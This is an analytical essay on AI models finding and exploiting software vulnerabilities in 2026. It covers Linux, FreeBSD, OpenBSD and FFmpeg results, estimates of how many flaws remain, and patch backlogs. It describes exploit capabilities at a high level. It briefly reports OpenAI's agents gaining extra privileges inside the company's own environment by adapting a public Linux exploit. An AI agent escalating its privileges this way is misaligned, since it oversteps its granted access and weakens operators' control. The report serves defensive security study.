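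OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before reporting a flaw to the kernel's maintainers. By November 7 the company had sent them 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). If all of these came from the 948, OpenAI had yet to report about two-thirds of the flaws. However, people were already publicly discussing about a third of the 948, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026).

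The agents skipped the other 93 percent of the kernel mostly because an ordinary user can't reach that code or because it matters little for security. It may contain just as many bugs per line, but fewer of them should give an attacker root access, so it would be wrong to multiply 948 by 14 to cover the whole kernel.

The 55 percent doesn't apply to kernel bugs in general either. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors from 2024 and 2025. The model classed 40 of them as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 gave it root, so it could use at least a fifth of the list. A July 2026 message archived by Openwall describes a stricter filter, in which Claude models assessed 267 kernel fixes, flagged 63 as apparently serious, and after closer analysis kept 27, or 10 percent, for a final attempt to refute them. That work relied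 on analysing the source code, which can miss an attack that an agent would discover by trying. Before looking for bugs, OpenAI's agents had also selected code that an attacker could reach.

### The effect of a stronger model

OpenAI ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same system, and it exploited 166 flaws. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. In June, OpenAI had announced 24 Linux root exploits that a still older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, produced outside this system.

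The factor of 5.7 reflects skill at both finding and exploiting flaws. *ExploitGym* tests only exploitation, by giving a model an input that triggers a known flaw and requiring a working exploit. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157, or 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. OpenAI later reported scores of 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a factor of only 1.5.

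This suggests that the newer model led in the kernel largely because it found more flaws, though the two comparisons used different older models. As with the fuzzers tested on GCC, a count from one searcher includes only the flaws it can find, so the 948 is best read as a minimum for the code that the agents searched.

### What "local" leaves out

In all 948 attacks, the attacker already has an account on the machine. OpenAI's agents looked for code that a user with few privileges could reach, so the result provides very little evidence of how many kernel flaws someone without an account could exploit over a network.

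How much a local flaw matters depends on who else can run code on the machine. In May 2026, months before OpenAI's announcement, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman called the recent flaws "very minor" given how many systems have untrusted users, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. On a personal computer with one owner, an attacker has to get in some other way first.

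The risk is much greater where strangers share a kernel. The security company Bugcrowd ranked systems by their exposure to Copy Fail, another local Linux flaw. It gave top priority to clusters that run several customers' software on shared machines, shared servers for building software, and sandboxes where AI systems run code. It gave ordinary priority to machines that serve only one customer.

AI agents can be the untrusted users. On July 19, 2026, some of OpenAI's agents gained extra privileges inside one of the company's environments by finding a published exploit for a known Linux flaw and adapting it to the machine, SecurityWeek reports. They could already run code there, so they didn't need a remote attack.

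A local flaw can also be the last step in a remote attack. Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos Preview to combine a browser flaw, a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation into a web page that could write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited it. The attacker needed no account on the machine, because the victim's browser ran the first piece of hostile code.

OpenAI's Linux results include no remote attacks because of where the agents looked. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks in an exploit-development test based on flaws in the server programs GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. The model also helped develop exploits for a critical flaw in the compression library Brotli that allowed remote code execution in affected programs.

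### What Mythos Preview could exploit

Anthropic's comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects shows a much steeper drop from crashes to control. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest tiers and a handful in the next two, and it reached the top tier, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. That is about one in 700 of the roughly 7,000 entry points, or about one crash in 60. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third tier once and went no higher.

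The drop is steep partly because each entry point got a single run. OpenAI had a separate stage for turning bugs into exploits, so Anthropic's low share doesn't show that the other crashes were harmless.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla fixed them all in version 148. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, succeeded 181 times and came close another 29 times.

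Those 181 successes must include different exploits for the same flaw, because Opus 4.6 had led to only 112 Firefox bug reports in total. Carlini and colleagues note that the test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. The test shows a large gain in the model's skill, but a real attacker would also have had to get past those defences.

The most serious flaw that Anthropic described in detail was in the NFS file server of FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. The flaw was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet gain root access without logging in. After the initial request, Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of the kernel's files over several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help.

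In a familiar kind of mistake, code that handles the client's credentials accepted up to 400 bytes but had room for only 96. A stack canary would normally have stopped the attack, and Carlini and colleagues admit they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code for that reason. But FreeBSD used a compiler setting that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this array held integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the kernel's location in memory, so the attacker didn't need an information leak.

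Linux was harder to attack remotely. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the kernel that allow writes outside the proper memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them remotely. But after several thousand scans, the model had no working remote exploit, because the kernel's layers of protection blocked its attempts. It also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but failed to turn it into a working attack.

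In OpenBSD the worst find was the 1998 flaw, which only crashes a machine, although repeated crashes can take a company's network offline.

### Why the targets differed

The searches varied so much in cost and method that their results don't rank the systems by safety.

| Target | Model | Effort | Worst reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | GPT-6 Cyber | $1,213,430 | 948 local privilege escalations |
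| Linux | Mythos Preview | Several thousand scans | Local root from combined flaws |
| FreeBSD | Mythos Preview | Several hours | Remote root |
| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Remote crash |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | About $10,000 | Small memory write |

OpenAI spent about 60 times as much searching Linux as Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. At OpenAI's rate of $1,280 per flaw, Anthropic's $20,000 would have paid for only about 16 of the 948 Linux flaws. A million-dollar search of OpenBSD by a newer model, looking for flaws that local users could exploit, might find many more. OpenBSD probably has fewer flaws to find because it has far less code than Linux, but no published search separates the effect of code size from the effect of search effort.

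Different protections best explain the different results on Linux and FreeBSD. Using the same model, the same team found memory errors in both systems that a remote attacker could trigger. It took over FreeBSD, where two standard protections were missing, but failed to take over Linux. The comparison includes only one FreeBSD flaw, and the Linux errors may have been harder to exploit for other reasons.

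The answer also depends on which kinds of flaws the searchers looked for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. Canaries and address randomisation do not protect against flaws that corrupt no memory, such as the faulty password check in OpenBSD's PPP code, which lets the wrong person in.

Carlini and colleagues expect some protections to lose their value, since many work by making an attack tedious and a model run at scale can get through tedious steps quickly. They think hard barriers, including address randomisation, will last. Yet Mythos Preview got around address randomisation in Linux by adding an information leak to the attack, so even that barrier depends on developers continuing to fix leaks. The 291 leaks in OpenAI's results may therefore be more useful to attackers than they look.

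### The share that attackers use

Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published vulnerabilities, according to 2026 figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reported in November. VulnCheck counts flaws that attackers have used, so its figure is compatible with a search in which more than half of the reproduced bugs led to root.

Someone who wants root on a Linux desktop needs only one of the 948 flaws. If every attacker chose the same one, the share exploited would be 0.1 percent, even though all 948 work. Attackers have good reason to prefer flaws that are reliable, affect many machines and don't require an account. They also tend to reuse an exploit while enough machines remain unpatched. Some attacks are missing from the figures because nobody notices them.

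For these reasons, 1.4 percent of a project's remaining flaws would be a poor estimate of how many an attacker could use. The share can also stay flat while the number of exploited flaws rises. VulnCheck's figure barely changed in 2026, but the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, so the number exploited must have roughly doubled too.

Google's threat researchers instead count the disclosed flaws that they class as high-risk. The Hacker News reports that this count rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August, while all disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. The high-risk share remained small, but it rose from 2.6 to 3.3 percent as AI tools added thousands of reports. It would have fallen if nearly all the newly reported flaws had been trivial.

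The cost of writing an exploit has helped limit how many flaws attackers use, and that cost is falling. Mythos Preview turned one published Linux flaw into a root exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, work that Carlini and colleagues say used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* gives the average time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative average means that attacks typically began before the date from which the delay is counted. These averages cover only flaws that attackers chose to exploit, but for those, a patch issued on the day of disclosure would often have come too late.

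## Do separate searches find the same bugs, and is the supply running out?

The 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found are a minimum, since another searcher might find flaws the agents missed. A second search of the same code gives some idea of how many they missed. Few flaws probably remain if it finds mostly the same ones as the first search, and many more if it finds mostly different ones.

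### A total from two searches

Ecologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many of a second catch have marks. The method, capture-recapture, takes one line of arithmetic. If one search finds *n1* flaws, another finds *n2*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is:

```
N = n1 × n2 / m
30 × 20 / 12 = 50
```

In this example, the first search found 30 flaws, the second found 20, and 12 were on both lists. The first search found 60 percent of the flaws on the second list. If that list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first search's 30 are 60 percent of the total, so the total would be 50. The two lists contain 38 different flaws, which would leave 12 unfound.

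The result depends heavily on the overlap. With the same 30 and 20 finds, it would change as follows:

| Flaws in common | Estimated total | Found so far | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| 12 | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| 6 | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| 2 | 300 | 48 | 252 |

The estimate is least reliable when the lists share few bugs. One more match in the bottom row would lower the total from 300 to 200, and with no matches the formula gives no finite answer.

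### Shared blind spots and separate files

The formula works only if a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, and searchers tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, which any search has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 80 hard ones with a 10 percent chance. Two searches would each find about 26 flaws, with about 17 in common, and the formula would give a total of 40 instead of 100. The searches would have found 35 different flaws between them, so the estimate would be that 5 remained, when the actual number was 65.

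Bugs that neither searcher could find don't affect the estimate. Two runs of one AI model probably share most of their blind spots, so a high overlap between them mainly shows that the model has found what it can. Different models may also share many blind spots if they learned from the same public code and accounts of past bugs.

Searchers who look in different places cause the opposite error. Suppose 100 files contain one flaw each, and two searchers read 55 files apiece, with 10 files in common. If they spot every flaw in the files they read, they will have found all 100, but the formula gives a total of 55 × 55 / 10, or about 300. Carlini and colleagues deliberately assigned their agents to different files, so a low overlap between those agents would not indicate that many flaws remain.

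### Rediscovery before AI

Rescorla argued in 2004 that two people would rarely find the same flaw because the pool of flaws was so large. A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* checked this against Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004.

Microsoft had credited outside reporters for 182 flaws. Two or three people had independently found each of 14 of these, or 7.7 percent. Ozment confirmed this from the finders' own announcements or by writing to them. Two people reported one flaw nine days apart, and three people found another within 62 days.

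Ozment thought the true rate of rediscovery was higher, because Microsoft didn't always credit later reporters and a patch usually arrived within three months, after which nobody could rediscover the flaw. But Microsoft may also have treated two similar flaws as one, which would make the measured rate too high.

These cases led Ozment to reject the assumption that rediscovery is too rare to matter. They are weaker evidence against a large pool of flaws. Ecologists use a formula called Chao1 to estimate the number of unseen species. Applied to the 168 flaws with one reporter and the 12 with exactly two, it gives 168² / (2 × 12), or about 1,200 unreported flaws. This estimate is very rough and probably too high, because early patches left little time for second reports. But it shows that Rescorla could have been wrong about rediscovery and still right that the pool was large.

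Two larger studies followed in 2017. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, studied a private research group's collection of about 200 exploits for unpublished flaws. Other people found and published only about 5.7 percent of those flaws in a year, and the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

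| Study | Flaws | Share that others also found | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | More than 4,300 | 15–20% | One year |
| RAND | About 200 | 5.7% | One year |

The two 2017 studies sampled different flaws, which may explain why their rediscovery rates differ by a factor of about three. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to developers, and bounty hunters often search the same popular products with similar tools. RAND's data came from a group that had kept flaws it could exploit, which were probably harder to find than average. RAND also learned of a rediscovery only when someone published it, so its rate excludes those that attackers and governments kept secret. A mixture of easy and hard flaws, as in the example above, would produce both results.

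### Five AI searches of FFmpeg

FFmpeg, the video library, had been heavily searched for bugs long before AI agents arrived. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) described two years of fuzzing in Google's data centres that had led to more than a thousand fixes. Since 2025, four organisations have searched FFmpeg with AI.

| Searcher | Date | New flaws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
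| Google's Big Sleep | 2025 | 13 | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | No total given | About $10,000 |
| depthfirst | After Anthropic | 21 | About $1,000 |
| AISLE | Late July 2026 | 21 | Not stated |
| AISLE | August 2026 | 7 | Not stated |

The security startup depthfirst had no access to Mythos Preview. Its report, *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, explains that it wanted to test whether the models it could use would rediscover the flaws found earlier and also find new ones. Its agent first worked out where hostile input enters the program, then followed that input through the code and built a file or message to trigger each suspected flaw. The oldest of the 21 flaws dated from 2003, according to The Hacker News. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* reports that another let an attacker run code by sending a single 183-byte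 packet.

The numbers in the table can't be used in the capture-recapture formula because they count only new flaws, so no flaw can appear on two lists. FFmpeg's developers also fix flaws as reports come in, so later searches can't find the same ones. To measure the overlap, someone would have to run depthfirst's or AISLE's system on the version that Google first searched and count how many of Google's 13 flaws it found.

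The sequence does show how much each search missed. In August, AISLE found an overflow from 2007, in code that writes MPEG program streams, that all four earlier searches had missed, including AISLE's own in July. If all 28 of AISLE's flaws were already present when depthfirst searched, depthfirst found 21 of at least 49 flaws then in the code, or at most 43 percent.

Part of the reason may be that the searchers looked at different parts of the code. FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines of code and handles hundreds of formats. Anthropic found flaws in the decoders for H.264, H.265 and AV1 video. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* describes another in the decoder for Dirac, a less common format, and *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J* describes one in the code that opens DHAV files. The August flaws were in what AISLE calls "less-traveled protocol handlers", such as the code for the streaming protocols RIST and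 DASH. If new finds come mostly from formats that nobody had searched, they should become rarer as fewer such formats remain. New finds in files that several agents had already read would be more worrying, but a list of flaws doesn't show which files an agent read without finding any.

Ecologists can also estimate a population by catching animals and not putting them back. If a second catch with the same effort is a third as large as the first, the first catch probably took two-thirds of the population. AISLE reported 21 issues in its first batch and seven in its second, which would imply about 31 or 32 flaws in all, including three or four that its system could still find. But only six of the first 21 issues received CVEs, whereas all seven in the second batch did. The method gives no estimate for CVEs because their number rose between batches. Different researchers reported the two batches,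 and AISLE gave no figures for the effort behind either, so the apparent decline may be very weak evidence that the supply is running out.

### Flaws that several searchers found

Sometimes two searchers do find the same flaw before anyone has fixed it. Google's firmware security team found the EDK II network-boot flaw in May 2026, and Anthropic found it in early September, according to The Hacker News. The flaw was publicly disclosed in October. Before an engineer sees a suspected flaw, Google's Gemini-based system cross-checks it, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code. Anthropic used its own model and different tools.

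One shared flaw is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws each company found. The formula gives a total of one flaw in the package if each company found only this one, but 100 if each found ten and had only this one in common. Both companies may also have looked there for the same reasons, since the PixieFail flaws had already drawn attention to the package and TianoCore had ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained code. Shared attention raises the overlap in this package without reducing the number of flaws elsewhere.

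Anthropic's public record of its finds has revealed other double discoveries. The security firm VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though some of those patches could have been accidental repairs. Anthropic had reported fewer than 10 percent of its findings by then, and a long wait gives other people more time to find the same flaws. In an earlier case that VulnCheck describes, AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic's published accuracy rate doesn't separate new finds from old ones, because Anthropic counts duplicates as correct results (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

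The overlap is better documented in Linux. Fadilpašić reports that about a third of the 948 flaws OpenAI found were already under public discussion. If the 948 are a fair sample of all such flaws in the code OpenAI searched, the total, including any OpenAI missed, is about three times the number that other people had publicly identified. That number isn't known, but 400 would imply a total of about 1,200, and 1,000 would imply about 3,000.

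Even the one-third is an uncertain measure of overlap. The true overlap could be larger, because the figure leaves out flaws that others had found but not yet made public. It could also be smaller if an agent had seen public discussion of some of the flaws, because it would not have found those independently.

Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, gave a similar figure in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, saying that roughly 30 percent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. This isn't enough for an estimate either, because it doesn't show how the duplicates were spread across flaws. If 100 reports covered 30 flaws reported twice and 40 reported once, 30 reports would be duplicates and Chao1 would estimate about 27 unseen flaws. There would also be 30 duplicates if one obvious flaw had 31 reports and 69 flaws had one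 each, but Chao1 would then give no finite estimate because no flaw was reported exactly twice.

### Why low overlap can still spoil a secret

Developers often keep a reported flaw secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. In April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on a security mailing list that any language model would give a similar result to anyone who asked a similar question, so people should treat flaws found this way as "already publicly known". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) quoted his argument and offered more evidence for it. In May 2026, a parallel discovery forced early disclosure of a Linux local privilege escalation flaw, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

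Bachmeyer's premise is too strong as a general claim. If every model gave the same results, depthfirst would have found nothing new in FFmpeg after Google and Anthropic had searched it. But embargoes can fail even when two searchers rarely find the same flaws, because many people are searching. If each of 20 searchers independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw during its embargo, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 64 percent.

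Some developers also worried that a model might learn about a secret flaw from one user and reveal it to another. Greg Dahlman, quoted by iTnews, thought this unlikely, because these embargoes last 14 days at most and companies take much longer to train a new model. If he is right, most double discoveries during an embargo are independent.

### Mozilla's case for a finite supply

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the 271 fixes in Firefox 150, concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all. The Next Web attributes the claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

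Mozilla argues that attackers have long had an advantage because a browser has too much code for its developers to check completely, while an attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it. Eliminating attacks seemed unrealistic, so browser makers aimed to make them very expensive. Fuzzing helped, but it covered some parts of the code much better than others, and finding the flaws it missed required paying human experts. If a model can find every flaw those experts can, Mozilla reasons, discovery becomes cheap for both sides and attackers lose their advantage.

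Mozilla doesn't expect stronger models to uncover a new class of flaw beyond human understanding. Its engineers had seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and no kind or complexity of bug that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. They expect this to last because Firefox is designed in separate parts so that people can reason about it. In a footnote, they warn that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow.

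Any fixed version of a program has a finite number of flaws, but the number could be 300 or 30,000. Mozilla's evidence concerns the kinds of flaw a model can find, not how many it has found. People can also miss a flaw for decades and understand it at once when someone points it out. The 1998 OpenBSD flaw, for example, takes only a few steps to explain. A reader commenting at LWN similarly wrote that people may be able to understand a bug that nobody could have found.

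Mozilla's argument is more convincing if defenders only have to find the flaws that attackers' tools would find. They would need to run each new model and fix what it finds before attackers get anything as good. They would also need more than one system. By August, Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more in curl, but AISLE's system then found six vulnerabilities there, which an attacker with a different system could also have found.

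### Further layers, or just better odds?

The opposing view is that each stronger searcher finds flaws that earlier ones could not. In April 2026, for example, Carlini and colleagues named the 27-year-old OpenBSD crash as the oldest flaw they had found in any software. In October, Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* listed a successful attack on a 37-year-old bug in OpenBSD's kernel, which gave the attacker root. The bug is older than OpenBSD, which split from an earlier system in 1995. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD had apparently missed it.

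Anthropic's later work suggests the same thing. *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model made possible, including taking over Chrome or Safari after one click, getting past Android's lock screen, and running code remotely on Linux without the user doing anything. In April, several thousand scans with Mythos Preview had not produced a working remote attack on the Linux kernel. Anthropic didn't test the two models under the same conditions, and part of the difference may be that the unreleased model is better at combining flaws rather than finding them.

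A newer model may find more flaws because it has a better chance of spotting each one, not because it has reached a new layer. In that case, an older model would find most of the same flaws after enough attempts. Another LWN reader concluded from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that existing models could probably have found most of the Firefox flaws. In those tests, Mythos Preview matched earlier models' results with much less computation, or succeeded more often with the same amount.

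The two explanations have different implications for how many flaws are left. If newer models only improve the odds, their lists should increasingly overlap, and the total should level off. If they find flaws that older models almost never would, a high overlap between two current models would be little help in predicting what the next one will find. A researcher could test this by running an older model many more times on the same version of a program and counting how many of the newer model's finds it eventually made. Anthropic's comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects can't show which explanation is right, because each model had only one attempt at each entry point.

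Bug discoveries in Linux are still increasing. The number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release has roughly quadrupled, and TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in Linux and other open-source projects. The increase could mean that a very large supply of flaws remains, or that a burst of searching is quickly using up a smaller one. A fall in discoveries would be evidence that Linux was running out of flaws only if people were still searching at least as hard, with models at least as good.

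## Are old flaws being fixed faster than new ones are added?

The number of CVEs that developers fixed in each Linux release roughly quadrupled in 2026. That leaves fewer latent vulnerabilities only if developers removed flaws faster than they added them:

```
flaws at year's end = flaws at the start + flaws added − flaws removed
```

Suppose a project starts the year with 1,000 flaws, and its developers add 100 and fix 250. It ends the year with 850. If AI tools had helped the same developers write twice as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, they would have added 200 and the project would have ended with 950.

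Fixes are much easier to count than new flaws, because a fix enters the statistics at once, while a new flaw doesn't appear in them until someone finds it. The exponential curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted implies that people find only about 22 percent of flaws within a year of their introduction. AI searches may have shortened that wait, but many of the flaws added in 2026 will still not be found until later years.

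### New code, incomplete fixes and returning flaws

Qu (2026) observed that more kernel code means more bugs even if the rate of mistakes stays the same. Intel, for example, contributed 8.4 percent of the kernel's commits and about 11 percent of its bugs. Qu thought Intel's higher share of bugs might reflect the complexity of hardware drivers.

AI could raise or lower the number of new flaws. If developers write twice as much code with AI, the number of flaws per line has to halve to keep additions level. AI also reviews code, and any flaw it catches before a release doesn't count as an addition. Good measurements of flaws per line in code written with AI are hard to find for major open-source projects. Tests of AI-written code have mostly used short exercises, which are a poor guide to a kernel or a browser.

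A fix can add a new flaw or leave part of the old one in place. The first patches for Shellshock and Log4Shell were both incomplete. A flaw can also return years after a successful fix, as one did in OpenSSH, the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins.

By default, OpenSSH's server gives a user 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the server, whatever it is doing, and runs a function called a signal handler. In old versions, the handler wrote a log message, which could involve reserving memory. If the interruption came while the server was halfway through reserving memory, its records of free memory were inconsistent, and the handler could corrupt them. With the right timing, an attacker who never logged in might be able to run code as root.

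OpenSSH's developers fixed this in 2006 by making the server exit at that point without writing to the log. Debian, a Linux distribution that maintained an older version, wrote its own fix incorrectly, which led to another CVE in 2008. In October 2020, a developer reorganised OpenSSH's logging code and accidentally removed the lines that made the handler safe. The flaw returned in the next major release and remained until July 2024, when Qualys disclosed it as regreSSHion.

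On a 32-bit test system, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to get the timing right. The server accepted up to 100 connections every 120 seconds:

```
10,000 attempts / 100 × 120 seconds = 12,000 seconds, about 3.3 hours
```

Address randomisation roughly doubled the attack time to six to eight hours. Qualys had not completed an attack on 64-bit systems, which most servers use, but it estimated that more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers were exposed to the internet.

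The regreSSHion flaw in OpenSSH lasted more than 18 years from its first commit to its last fix, but people who kept the software up to date were safe from it for about 14 of those years. When comparing flaws fixed with flaws added, it is more useful to count it as a fix in 2006 and an addition in 2020. Developers usually guard against a returning flaw with a regression test, which tries to reproduce the old failure after every change, but this is difficult when the flaw appears only once in 10,000 attempts.

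### Reports and fixes in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures across all kinds of software rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that many of them came from a few vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. Epoch AI, a research group, restricts its figures to 21 well-known organisations because submissions from less reputable sources make the totals noisy. Google's count also includes flaws of every age, so its rise alone can't show that the number of old ones is falling.

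Firefox provides better evidence. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, and developers are very unlikely to have added as many new ones that month. The number of latent vulnerabilities in Firefox therefore almost certainly fell, though nobody knows what share of the total those fixes removed.

Fixes may also be arriving faster than new bug reports in the Linux kernel's bpf code. In November, Linus Torvalds passed on that claim from the code's lead developer. Torvalds thought that most other areas hadn't reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). If the claim is right, the number of known bpf bugs is falling, but many unknown ones could remain.

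Kernel developers have also removed flaws by deleting old code. TechSpot reports that maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all of the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone technology, after AI tools produced a stream of bug reports. Deleting code removes every flaw in it, including any that tools would have missed, but this helps only people who move to a version without that code.

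The most detailed public record covering many projects is Anthropic's dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Not yet patched |
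|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The number of reports waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. Some of the 4,458 may not need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and warns that these may include false positives.

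VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical of Project Glasswing, the programme behind many of these finds. It counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes between early September and November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a detailed list that accompanies the dashboard. The figure of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report.

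The larger figure is the better measure of removals, because a patch works even if nobody replies to an email about it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September, so by the larger count maintainers had patched another 208 by November, not 15. Dividing by all 37,966 findings would also be unfair, since outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic sells the models that found the flaws, so both have a reason to prefer their own count. Even the larger count shows reports arriving much faster than patches.

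### The work between a report and a fix

To fix a reported flaw, someone has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could reach it, check that nobody has already reported it, write a patch, and test that the patch doesn't break anything else. In *Patch the Planet*, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, engineers do most of this before a maintainer sees the report. They compare each finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates, reassess the severity, and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. OpenAI credits this work with keeping many false positives out of the maintainers' backlog.

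Much of the queue forms before reports reach a project. By November, the security firms Anthropic hired had confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) likewise named human validation as the bottleneck.

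The models' severity ratings aren't enough to decide which reports to handle first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If a model rates nearly every flaw as urgent, maintainers still have to rank the reports themselves.

AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but its patches still take work to review and finish. Greg Kroah-Hartman described using a deliberately crude prompt to ask a model for kernel problems and fixes. It returned 60, and about two-thirds of the patches were right, but even those needed tidying, better descriptions and integration with other changes. Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, stopped offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. Slashdot quotes him saying that AI had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review".

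Some flaws are also technically hard to fix. PHP's developers had already struggled with their memory-corruption flaw for months when Calif showed that it allowed remote code execution, and they took another 71 days to release a fix.

OpenAI says the kernel's maintainers have moved quickly to patch the flaws it reported. But even quick maintainers can't start on a fix until OpenAI's own researchers have checked the report.

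A much smaller search suggests that maintainers fix most flaws when reports are few and well checked. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, reported 120 AI-found flaws in 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80 percent of them. Those flaws may have been easier to fix than the ones Anthropic found, and each project received only eight reports on average. Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down so they have time to design patches.

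### From the source code to the machine

Developers usually fix a bug first in the main branch, the version of the code they are currently working on. Most people run a numbered release, so someone must also copy the fix into each release that the project still supports. Programmers call this backporting.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched popular projects for security fixes that were in the main branch but missing from the latest release. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that his scans had returned thousands of results. Some may prove harmless, but he described serious vulnerabilities in well-known projects. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security problem, and often put the advisory's number in the commit message. The fixes missed the release because backporting is mostly manual and only the maintainers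 know which versions still need it. Some maintainers had created a label to start backports automatically but never used it.

The gap between committing a fix and releasing it can also appear when everyone behaves reasonably. In February 2026 Anthropic publicised a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. The developers had already committed a fix, but no release contained it because the latest one dated from September 2025, according to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall.

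Firmware fixes go through more steps before they reach a server. When the EDK II project fixes a flaw, each server maker has to add the fix to its own firmware, test it on each model and publish an update. The owner must then install it, which usually means restarting the server. EDK II disclosed its 18-year-old network-boot flaw in October. On December 1, *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) still advised owners to track the fix separately for every model they had.

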